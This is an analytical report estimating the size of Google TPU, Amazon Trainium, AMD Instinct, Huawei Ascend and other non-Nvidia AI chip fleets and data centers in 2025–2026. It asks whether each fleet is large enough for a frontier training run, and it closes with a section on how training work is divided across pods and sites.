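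Bank analysts' chip counts are a rough outside check on Epoch AI's estimate. 龙 reports in *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”* that they come to about 2.4 million TPUs in 2025, with 4.3 million expected in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet grew by about 2.8 million H100e in 2025, which would be 1.15 H100e per chip. That is about right for a year in which Google bought mostly v6e chips and then began to switch to Ironwood. The 2026 forecast is well above Epoch AI's pace, even if that pace is 800,000 chips a quarter, so Epoch AI's count is too low if the bank is right.

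### The generations that matter for training

Google optimized some of the chips in this fleet for inference. Developers can also train models on those chips, but a stricter test is whether the training-focused chips would be enough on their own. Epoch AI classifies two generations, v5p and Ironwood, as training-focused.

Google announced v5p in December 2023. It has a bit less than half the peak speed of an H100, so a run of Grok 4's size, which takes 163,000 H100e on the 90-day yardstick, would need about 351,000 v5p chips. By the end of 2024, Google had bought about 537,000, equal to 249,000 H100e. In principle, Google could therefore have done a run of that size on v5p chips alone, half a year before xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI assumes that v5p production continued at a roughly constant rate through fiscal 2025, which would bring the v5p total to about 0.5 million H100e by the end of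 that year, more than the cautious threshold of 423,000.

Ironwood went into production in the second half of 2025 and is about five times as fast as v5p. Its peak 8-bit speed is 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 2.33 H100e, so 70,000 Ironwoods would be enough for a run of Grok 4's size. Google links them in pods of up to 9,216 chips. A full pod has a peak speed of 4.25 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 21,500 H100e. Eight full pods would meet the main threshold and twenty would meet the cautious threshold, if the pods can work together efficiently.

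Google split its eighth-generation TPU into two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Reports about them conflict. The Next Web gives late 2027 as the target for both, with Broadcom designing 8t and MediaTek designing 8i. But CRN reports that Broadcom began production shipments of 8i in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026, and that Tan described its performance as at least comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU. The average of 2.5 H100e per TPU in the third quarter is slightly above Ironwood's speed. A small number of faster chips could explain the difference, but so could rounding. Either way, 8t can't yet make up much of the fleet, so Google's main chip for a training run in 2026 is Ironwood.

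### TPUs that belong to other companies

Until 2026, Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, and other companies could only rent them in its cloud. Google's own fleet stopped including every TPU in the second quarter of 2026, when Google Cloud recorded its first revenue from selling TPU systems, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Google now sells complete systems to customers such as Anthropic, which put them in their own data centers, and sells TPUs through a cloud computing joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

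Anthropic is the largest of these customers. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs, which Google and Anthropic confirmed in October 2025. A million Ironwoods would equal 2.3 million H100e, though some may be rented and some may not have arrived yet. Broadcom plans to deliver enough Ironwoods to Anthropic in 2026 to use one gigawatt of power. By Nesov's ratio of 300 megawatts to 200,000 H100s, a gigawatt would run about 670,000 H100s. Ironwood does more arithmetic per watt, so the delivery should be equivalent to more than 670,000 H100e.

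Google's direct sales look smaller so far. IEEE ComSoc quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026. By the same ratio, that is at least 200,000 H100e. These sales may overlap with Broadcom's deliveries to Anthropic, since both accounts include Anthropic as a buyer.

These sales take fairly little away from Google's own fleet. If Anthropic had bought all of its million TPUs and they had all arrived by the end of September, Google would still have had 5.4 million of the 7.7 million H100e. Even if every TPU shipped in 2026 had gone to someone else, Google would have kept the 3.7 million H100e it owned at the start of the year.

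The sales matter more to the objection to Nvidia-only rules because they create new operators. An Anthropic fleet of a million Ironwoods would be fourteen times the size needed to complete a run like Grok 4's in 90 days, and Google would not have to take part.

### Could the estimate be wrong by enough to matter?

The table shows what share of each fleet a run would occupy on the 90-day yardstick.

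| Fleet | Size (H100e) | Grok 4's size (163,000 H100e) | Cautious threshold (423,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's v5p chips, end of 2024 | 0.25 million | 65% | too small |
| All Google's TPUs, end of 2024 | 0.94 million | 17% | 45% |
| All Google's TPUs, end of 2025 | 3.7 million | 4% | 11% |
| One million Ironwoods | 2.3 million | 7% | 18% |
| All TPUs, end of September 2026 | 7.7 million | 2% | 5% |

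Google's fleet at the end of 2025 would be too small for a run of Grok 4's size only if Epoch AI's estimate were 23 times too high. It would fall short of the cautious threshold if the estimate were almost nine times too high.

The estimate stays well above both thresholds even if four of its inputs are changed to lower it. Suppose that custom chips were 60% of Broadcom's AI revenue instead of 65%, that Google bought 80% of them instead of 90%, that Broadcom's margin was 65% instead of 60%, and that the January revision of the mix was a mistake. If all four were true at once, and applied to the whole stock, the estimate would fall by 47%, to about 2 million H100e, which is still twelve times the main threshold and almost five times the cautious one.

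Google's spending also gives a minimum that doesn't depend on the mix of TPU versions. Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in fiscal 2025. The most expensive version per H100e in the 2024 table is v5e, at $13,600. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on v5e, which it had stopped buying, it would have received about 880,000 H100e that year. That is twice the cautious threshold and more than the 676,000 H100e that the same run would need at a pessimistic 25% utilization.

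## How large is Amazon's Trainium fleet?

Unlike Google, Amazon has published a count of its main AI chip. Amazon (2026) announced on February 5, 2026, that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Trainium2, the second generation of Amazon's accelerator, launched in late 2024. At 0.66 H100e each, the 1.4 million chips equal about 920,000 H100e. That is 5.7 times the main threshold of 163,000 H100e and 2.2 times the cautious threshold of 423,000.

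"Landed" could mean that the chips were running or only that Amazon had received them. Amazon said in the same sentence that customers had taken up all its Trainium2 capacity, which suggests the chips were running. The count also seems to date from February 5 rather than the end of December. Including chips still waiting for installation would raise the 2025 total, and excluding those added in the five weeks after December would lower it. Epoch AI therefore uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and allows for an error of about 10%.

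The figure leaves out Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia. Estimates of how many Amazon deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Each is about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so together they would add between 40,000 and 200,000 H100e.

### From 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million

Before Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI had to estimate the fleet from data centers. It began with two campuses in Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic. One is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the other is in Madison, Mississippi. The calculation has three steps:

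1. Estimate the chips at the two sites. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI has about 714,000 at New Carlisle and 320,000 at Madison, or 1.03 million together.
2. Divide by Rainier's share of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI assumes 70% to 85%, because SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before Rainier, was about 15% of what it had by the end of the year.
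3. Divide by Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI assumes 60% to 90%, and calls this a rough guess.

The current version of this model gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. In March, Epoch AI withdrew an estimate of 2.5 million, which was based on the same kind of evidence and was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

It is hard to tell which step went wrong. If the two sites had 1.03 million chips, they held 74% of all Trainium2 chips. The midpoints of the assumed shares imply 58%, and their top ends imply at most 77%. If 58% was right instead, the sites had about 810,000 chips, and Epoch AI's count for them was about a quarter too high. Amazon's number for Rainier in February, "500,000+", is too imprecise to settle the question.

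Manufacturing data would have given a better answer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis put 2025 production at about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of just under 1.4 million.

A careful estimate of a fleet can be wrong by nearly a factor of two when the company discloses nothing. Epoch AI's estimate for Google has not had a comparable test, but an error of that size would still leave Google's fleet far above both thresholds. Such an error matters much more for a fleet only slightly larger than a run requires.

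### Trainium3 and the deliveries of 2026

Amazon's next chip, Trainium3, is nearly twice as fast. According to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), a server with 144 of these chips performs 362 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. That is about 2.5 × 10^15 per chip, or 1.27 H100e. As with Nvidia's Rubin, this figure could overstate the chip's speed in a 16-bit training run.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in a 2026 letter that Trainium3 had begun shipping at the start of the year and that customers had already reserved nearly all of it. Epoch AI's total for 2025 includes no Trainium3 chips.

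Amazon's later announcements are less helpful than the one in February:

- In April, Amazon (2026) reported landing more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months. More than half were Trainium, so the company added at least 1.05 million Trainium chips in that time.
- In July, Amazon (2026) said its chips business had passed $25 billion in annualized revenue. This can't be converted into a number of accelerators, because the business also includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, another line of Amazon chips.
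- In October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, as reported by Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so this rate gives about 2.25 million accelerators a year, including Nvidia's.

If half of those accelerators are Trainium, Amazon adds about 1.1 million Trainium chips a year, or roughly 0.8 million in the first nine months of 2026. Those 0.8 million chips would equal about 0.5 million H100e if all were Trainium2 and about 1 million if all were Trainium3. Adding the 0.92 million from 2025 gives a fleet of 1.5 million to 1.9 million H100e at the end of September 2026. A reasonable middle figure is 1.7 million, about 4% of the world's stock and less than a quarter of the estimate for all TPUs.

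The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that Trainium's share is one half. Amazon announced in April that it would deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs starting in 2026, which could have lowered that share. If the share fell to a third and the new chips were all Trainium2, the fleet would be about 1.3 million H100e.

The October rate is also only about 7% higher than the pace Amazon reported in April. Yet the company's capital spending is on course to rise from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Some of that money goes to robots and satellites, and newer chips may cost more. Still, the number of chips is growing much more slowly than spending, so most of the growth in computing power would have to come from faster chips.

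We can check the total against Amazon's data centers. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of three campuses that Amazon runs for Anthropic at 818,000 H100e (New Carlisle), 510,000 (Madison) and 170,000 (Ridgeland), or about 1.5 million together. Adding roughly 0.24 million for the Trainium2 chips outside Rainier at the end of 2025 gives 1.74 million, which is close to the middle figure. The check has two weaknesses. The Madison number is a projection that Epoch AI made in mid-2026 for September, when the site was due to grow from 210,000 H100e to 510,000. The same method also produced the overestimate of 2.5 million.

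Amazon owns these chips, but Anthropic is by far their largest user. Epoch AI roughly guesses that Anthropic had 60% to 90% of Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, which would be between 0.55 million and 0.83 million H100e. For now, other companies can use Trainium only through Amazon's cloud, though Amazon reportedly intends to offer it elsewhere by the end of 2027.

### The New Carlisle campus

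New Carlisle has more than half of the estimated 1.5 million H100e at the three campuses. The October 19, 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 818,000 H100e and 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power (the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling), at a capital cost of about $39 billion. Amazon says that Anthropic trains Claude on Rainier's chips, though some of the capacity may go to inference.

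To estimate the size of the site, Epoch AI needs the number of buildings in operation, the power each one supplies to its computers, and the computing power the chips deliver per watt.

Satellite images show how many buildings there are, when each roof is finished, and when backup generators are in place. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. The table shows the result.

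| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |

Power is harder to estimate from above. At many sites, Epoch AI infers it from the size of the cooling equipment, but New Carlisle cools its chips with outside air and has no external cooling plant to measure. Epoch AI can instead multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, which it considers more reliable when the count is known. For New Carlisle, the count comes from the head of Amazon's cloud division, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That number roughly fits the first seven buildings. For unfinished buildings, Epoch AI takes the power from an air quality permit filed in May 2026.

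Each of the first 16 buildings has about 57 MW of power. Trainium2 provides about 0.75 H100e per kilowatt, which gives 43,000 H100e per building, or about 65,000 Trainium2 chips. For the two newest buildings, Epoch AI's figures imply 1.04 H100e per kilowatt, the same ratio it projects for future buildings with Trainium3. Epoch AI therefore seems to have assumed Trainium3 for these two buildings, although its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2.

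The June 2025 figure is the firmest in the table because Amazon's statement supports it. The later figures depend on construction times. Epoch AI had expected the two newest buildings to be running by June 21, 2026, but an image from June 3 showed unfinished equipment around them, so it moved its estimate four months later. The June 3 image was still the most recent when Epoch AI updated the entry in October, so the last 132,000 H100e are inferred from the usual building schedule.

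### How New Carlisle ranks among the largest sites

New Carlisle has been the world's largest known AI data center several times, though its rank depends on whether one measures power or compute. By compute, it took first place in June 2025, lost it that October to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and led again in December 2025 and in March 2026. Meta's Prometheus campus overtook it on May 28, 2026, with about 760,000 H100e.

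By power, New Carlisle was still first on November 6, 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By November 30, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and put that site first on both measures:

| Site, November 30, 2026 | IT power | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
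| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle ranks second of the five sites by power but third by compute, because Trainium2 delivers less compute per watt than the chips at the other sites. Abilene has about 1.24 H100e per kilowatt, compared with 0.79 at New Carlisle. New Carlisle is also the only one of the five sites that does not rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

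Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the 10% difference between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 in early November is well within the likely error. Colossus 2's later 1.8-fold lead in compute is more likely to be real.

### A frontier run at New Carlisle alone

Suppose that Anthropic used the whole campus for one training run. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 1.62 × 10^21 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit speed is about half that, and at 40% utilization the campus would sustain

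1.62 × 10^21 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.24 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

This comes to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP per day, more than GPT-4's entire training run. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would take about 18 days. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the cautious upper value, would take about 46 days.

The table repeats the calculation for the earlier stages of construction and for a pessimistic utilization.

| New Carlisle | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
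|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (300,000 H100e) | 49 days | 88 days | 127 days |
| March 2026 (686,000 H100e) | 21 days | 38 days | 55 days |
| October 2026 (818,000 H100e) | 18 days | 32 days | 46 days |
| October 2026, 25% utilization | 29 days | 51 days | 74 days |

Even at the size Amazon's statement supports, the campus could have finished a run like Grok 4's in seven weeks. The March 2026 row also gives the result if the two newest buildings are not yet running, or if their chips perform poorly at 16-bit arithmetic.

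Not every chip would be available all the time. Epoch AI notes that large AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If 70% of the chips were working at any moment, the 18 days would become 26, and the 46 days would become 66.

The example also assumes that all 18 buildings can work on the same run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network connects them. But a developer that could train for 90 days would not need the whole campus. At 43,000 H100e per building, four buildings would be enough for a run of Grok 4's size, and ten would be enough for the cautious threshold.

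## Are AMD's Instinct chips and the smaller fleets large enough?

Google and Amazon own most of the chips they design, but AMD sells its Instinct chips to many buyers. The total number of Instinct chips can therefore be large even if no single owner has enough for a frontier run.

### From AMD's revenue to a number of chips

AMD does not publish how many Instinct chips it sells, and in most quarters it reports their revenue only as part of its data center business, which also sells EPYC server processors. Epoch AI estimates Instinct's share of that revenue, splits it among the models on sale, and divides each model's portion by its price.

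The estimate is firmest for 2024, because AMD disclosed that Instinct earned more than $5 billion that year. For 2025, Epoch AI had to infer the share from AMD's comments to investors. That share fell from about 47% at the end of 2024 to between 25% and 40% in the second quarter of 2025, when US export controls blocked a version made for China and demand for the MI325X was weak. It recovered to between 40% and 53% in the third quarter, after AMD launched the faster MI350 series.

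Data center revenue in that third quarter was $4.34 billion, so Instinct revenue was roughly $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion. The table shows how Epoch AI converts Instinct revenue into a number of chips, using its median estimates.

| Chip | Price | Chips | Spending | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | $12,500 | 46,000 | $0.57 billion | 1.32 | 61,000 |
| MI325X | $15,000 | 20,000 | $0.30 billion | 1.32 | 26,000 |
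| MI350X | $23,500 | 36,000 | $0.85 billion | 2.33 | 85,000 |
| MI355X | $27,500 | 12,000 | $0.34 billion | 2.54 | 32,000 |
| All | | 114,000 | $2.06 billion | | 203,000 |

The mix of models affects the estimate much less for Instinct than for TPUs. One H100e of computing power costs about $9,500 when bought as MI300X chips and $11,400 as MI325X chips, and the other two models fall in between. Attributing revenue to a different model therefore changes the estimated computing power by at most a fifth. The main uncertainty is how much of AMD's data center revenue comes from Instinct.

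Epoch AI's quarterly medians for January 2024 through September 2025 add up to 1.02 million H100e. The 226,000 H100e shipped in the last quarter of 2025 bring the total to about 1.24 million.

We can check that last quarter against AMD's accounts. AMD reported $5.4 billion of data center revenue, and The Next Platform's *AMD Finally Makes More Money On GPUs Than CPUs In A Quarter* (2026) estimated that Instinct had outsold EPYC for the first time, which would put Instinct's revenue at at least about $2.7 billion. About $390 million of that came from the MI308, a cut-down chip for China. At the third quarter's average of $10,200 per H100e, the remaining $2.3 billion corresponds to about 227,000 H100e, almost exactly the published estimate.

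### Extending the total to September 2026

The same method gives a range for the third quarter of 2026. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that data center revenue rose 97% on the year to $8.5 billion and that server processor sales more than doubled, so Instinct sales must have grown by less than 97%, to below about $4.1 billion. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*, reports that Instinct sales were a record, so they were above the $2.7 billion of late 2025. At $10,200 per H100e, sales in that range equal between 265,000 and 400,000 H100e.

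The first two quarters are less certain. Sales could have stayed at the late-2025 pace of 226,000 H100e a quarter, or come close to the top of the third quarter's range. The lower assumption is fairly safe for the second quarter, since AMD (2026) reported that data center revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier. Together, the three quarters add 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e, for a total of 2.0 to 2.4 million at the end of September.

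A middle figure of 2.2 million H100e is about 5.5% of the world's stock, close to AMD's 5% share of shipments at the end of 2025, so the extrapolation is not wildly off. The figure is more than 13 times the main threshold of 163,000 H100e and about five times the cautious threshold of 423,000.

### Meta's share, and everyone else's

No single company can use all of AMD's Instinct chips, because they are split among several buyers. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50% of the MI300X chips sold in 2024, Microsoft 30%, and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the Meta and Microsoft shares as high estimates, because it would be unusual for two buyers to take 80% of a product. It extends the estimates to 2025 with wide ranges, such as 30% to 60% for Meta.

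Some of AMD's other sales were unlikely to serve a frontier run by a US developer. The MI300A, designed mainly for scientific computing at sites such as US national laboratories, accounts for about 113,000 H100e, or 9% of AMD's total. AMD also sold $390 million of MI308s to China, or about 32,500 chips at Epoch AI's price figure of $12,000 each.

Meta's fleet is the best documented of any operator's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts it at 458,000 H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval 344,000 to 614,000), which is 37% of the vendor total. Omdia's ratios give much rougher estimates of about 275,000 H100e for Microsoft and 100,000 for Oracle. The table shows how long each fleet would take to finish a run at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

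| AMD chips at the end of 2025 | H100e | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,240,000 | 12 days | 31 days |
| Meta, top of interval | 614,000 | 24 days | 62 days |
| Meta, median | 458,000 | 32 days | 83 days |
| Meta, bottom of interval | 344,000 | 43 days | 111 days |
| Microsoft (rough) | 275,000 | 53 days | 138 days |
| Oracle (rough) | 100,000 | 147 days | 381 days |

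Meta had 2.8 times the chips it would need to meet the main threshold, but it exceeded the cautious threshold by only 8%, which is well within the margin of error. If the fleet's size is log-normally distributed, as Epoch AI's model assumes, there is about a two-in-three chance that Meta owned the 423,000 H100e needed to meet the cautious threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that 74% of all the chips Meta owned were in operation at the end of 2025. If the same share of its AMD chips was running, Meta had about 339,000 H100e in operation. Those chips could still finish a run of Grok 4's size in 43 days, but the larger run would take 112 days instead of 83. Poor utilization would be a bigger problem, because at 25% the larger run needs 676,000 H100e, which is above the top of the interval.

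Meta is a better candidate than Microsoft or Oracle in one respect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has no cloud division, while Microsoft and Oracle rent out much of their computing power. Meta can therefore decide how to use most of its chips.

The fleet also contains several generations of chip. In a run that mixes them, fast chips can end up waiting for slow ones, so a developer would prefer to use a single chip model. Meta might still have had enough MI300X chips. Those sold in 2024 equal about 429,000 H100e, so if Meta bought half, it got about 215,000 H100e. Its purchases that year would fall short of the main threshold only if its share was below 38%.

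The fleet has probably grown a lot since then. If Meta kept its 37% share of AMD's total, it owned about 0.8 million H100e of AMD chips by September 2026, nearly twice the cautious threshold. Microsoft would have had a little under 0.5 million. Both estimates assume AMD's customers bought in the same proportions in 2026, and there is little evidence for or against that.

### How large is the largest AMD site?

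AMD sites that are both running and big enough are hard to find. The best-documented large cluster is El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory in California, with about 44,500 MI300A chips. They equal about 44,000 H100e and would need eleven months for a run of Grok 4's size, or a little over two months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit for most of Anthropic's models. But the laboratory uses El Capitan for other work and is unlikely to train a commercial model on it.

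Oracle has announced two larger clusters. One would have 30,000 MI355X chips, equal to about 76,000 H100e, but it has no clear date. That is less than half the main threshold, though the cluster could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in a little over six months.

The other cluster would have 50,000 of the newer MI450 chips. Each chip would need to equal only 3.3 H100e to meet the main threshold, and the MI355X already reaches 2.5, so this cluster would very likely pass. The cautious threshold would require 8.5 H100e per chip. Oracle planned to have the cluster by the third quarter of 2026, but the schedule looks doubtful because in early November AMD was still expanding production of Helios, the server rack that houses the new chips, and Meta was testing early systems.

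A bigger AMD site could exist without outsiders knowing its size. None of the five largest known sites relies mainly on AMD chips, but an AMD site would need only 163,000 H100e to be large enough, less than a quarter of the computing power at any of those five. Meta could have that much AMD computing power on one campus. The evidence is too thin either to rule out a large AMD site or to count one.

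The connections between AMD's chips have also been a weakness. Before Helios, AMD's AI servers typically joined eight chips directly and relied on a slower network to reach any others. Nvidia's most common Blackwell system joins 72, and a full pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs joins 9,216. Helios extends the direct links to a whole rack. SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD Break the CUDA Moat* distinguishes these links, called the scale-up network, from the scale-out network that connects racks. A frontier run would need both, because even the new chips would fill hundreds of racks.

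AMD's software has had less use in large runs than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis, which uses the software daily on three generations of Instinct chips, says it files more bug reports each quarter than anyone else, but it also credits several AMD engineers with fixing problems quickly. For a developer planning its first large run on these chips, the pessimistic 25% utilization may be more realistic than 40%. At 25%, the main threshold rises to 260,000 H100e, which Meta's end-2025 fleet would still pass.

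AMD's position could change quickly if it delivers what its customers have ordered, including up to 2 gigawatts for Anthropic, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). But none of those contracts count here, because chips on order can't train anything yet.

### Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend fleet is smaller than AMD's, and even less is known about who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 180,000 H100e of Ascend chips in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, or 710,000 in total. The newer 910C accounts for about 70% of that total. Huawei has not published the 910C's 8-bit speed, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. This assumption matters little for the yardstick, which uses 16-bit arithmetic. The 910C's 16-bit rating is about 800 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.8 times that of an H100.

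Estimates of Ascend production in 2025 differ widely. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, which projected about 650,000 910C chips. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 910Cs and 350,000 of the older 910B. Using Bernstein's figures would reduce the two-year total to about 0.57 million H100e. The US Commerce Department put total Ascend production at only 200,000 chips.

Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, because Huawei had also been using processor dies from TSMC and imported memory. But if the department was right about the whole year, the two-year total would be about 0.33 million H100e, even if every chip had been a 910C. This would still pass the main threshold, but not the cautious one.

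Huawei's total production was presumably higher by September 2026. At its late-2025 pace of 132,000 H100e a quarter, it would have reached about 1.1 million.

It is harder to establish how many Ascend chips any one company operates. Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group, and warns that Huawei may not have sold everything it made. At the end of 2025, a single company would have needed 23% of all Ascend chips to complete a run of Grok 4's size in 90 days, and 60% to meet the cautious threshold. One company could plausibly hold 23%, but 60% is much less likely. A government could assemble a larger fleet if it could direct several companies to pool their chips.

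Chinese companies have little other computing power available. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest US cloud companies. That figure includes chips bought legally from Nvidia but not smuggled ones.

The known Ascend sites are small by American standards. The flagship center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If this ratio applies to computing power, Horinger has about 100,000 H100e. A run of Grok 4's size would take nearly five months there, and the cautious run would take more than a year.

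Cambricon, another Chinese designer, sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025. Each equals roughly a quarter of an H100, so the fleet comes to 35,000 H100e. Even with every chip in one place, it would barely be large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Cambricon's target for 2026 was 500,000 chips. At the same speed per chip, they would add 130,000 H100e and bring Cambricon's total just above the main threshold.

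### Chips that Meta, OpenAI and others design for themselves

Meta also designs its own accelerator, MTIA, with Broadcom's help. In March 2026, it said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of these chips. Epoch AI thinks most are the first two versions, each of which has a small fraction of an H100's speed. Even 500,000 chips would have to average a third of an H100's speed to reach the main threshold, and the older ones are probably well below that. The newer MTIA 300 could raise the average enough if Meta installs it in large numbers.

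OpenAI's own chip arrived too late to affect the totals above. OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in October 2025 and planned to install the first chips in the second half of 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e, which Epoch AI models as Nvidia chips. Without a shipment figure for the new chip, there is no basis for saying it passes any of the tests.

Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but released few details. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper, which would have been enough to pass the main threshold. But it missed a lower target in 2024 and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, so it probably fell well short of the 2025 target.

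Epoch AI believes that the chip designers missing from its data together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Ten percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 2 million H100e, so one of their fleets could exceed 163,000 H100e, but we have no particular reason to think that one does.

### Which of these fleets pass

The table applies both thresholds to the fleets at the end of 2025, and to the largest site with a usable estimate.

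| Fleet | Vendor total | Largest operator fleet | Largest documented site |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct | 1.24 million H100e: passes both | Meta, 458,000: passes the main threshold, and the cautious one narrowly | El Capitan, 44,000: too small |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.71 million: passes both | Unknown | Horinger, about 100,000: too small |
| Cambricon | 35,000: too small | Too small | Too small |
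| Meta's MTIA | Probably too small | Probably too small | Unknown |
| OpenAI's chip | None counted | None counted | None counted |

Of the chipmakers in this section, only AMD has supplied a documented fleet that is large enough, and only to one customer, Meta. If a rule covered only Nvidia chips, Meta could in principle move a training run the size of Grok 4's to its AMD chips, probably by linking several sites. Amazon's Trainium fleet is large enough by a wider margin on every measure, since its New Carlisle site alone has more computing power than all the AMD chips Meta owned at the end of 2025.

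## Can chips in many pods and sites work on one run?

A fleet can carry out a training run only if enough of its chips can work together, so the total number of chips isn't enough to judge by. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every parameter. They then combine their results, adjust the parameters, and start on the next batch. Each step depends on the one before, so chips that finish early have to wait for the slowest. A large run can take more than a million steps, so even short delays in each one add up.

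### Four ways to divide the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* distinguishes four ways to divide training among chips. These methods differ mainly in how often the chips have to exchange data.

- **Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrices among chips. The chips exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so they need the fastest links.
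- **Expert parallelism** is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, and the data for each token travels to the right ones and back in every block of layers.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips some of the model's layers. One group passes its output to the next, and developers cut the batch into small pieces so that later groups don't sit idle while they wait.
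- **Data parallelism** gives each group a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. In its simplest form, the groups exchange gradients once per step.

Developers keep the most frequent exchanges between chips on the fastest links. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta's large runs keep tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, can place pipeline stages in different zones, and use data parallelism across buildings. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives the usual recipe for TPUs, which is to split the model within a pod and the data between pods.

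### Links inside a pod

Inside a pod, chips link directly to their neighbors. On the v5p, each chip connects to six others in a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges, according to *How to Think About TPUs* in How To Scale Your Model. Google builds the grid from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips and joins the cubes through optical switches. A full pod measures 16 × 20 × 28 chips, or 8,960 in all.

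The switches also help with repairs. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that the older v4's switches could rearrange the cubes in about 10 seconds, and that it kept a few spare cubes in each pod. Ironwood's slightly larger pods combine the same kinds of direct links and optical switches (Yu and Berry, *A developer's guide to training with Ironwood TPUs*, 2026).

Each v5p chip has six links to other chips in its pod. Each link carries 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, for a total of 600 GB/s each way. A chip's share of the network between pods is about 6.25 GB/s, roughly a hundredth as much.

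Google's cheaper TPUs come in much smaller pods. A v5e or v6e pod has at most 256 chips, so a full v6e pod equals about 240 H100e, compared with 21,500 for an Ironwood pod. A run on v6e chips would therefore send far more of its traffic over the slower network. Without v5e and v6e chips, the usable TPU fleet would be about half as large, since roughly 4 million of the estimated 7.7 million H100e arrived in 2026, when Google was buying mainly Ironwoods.

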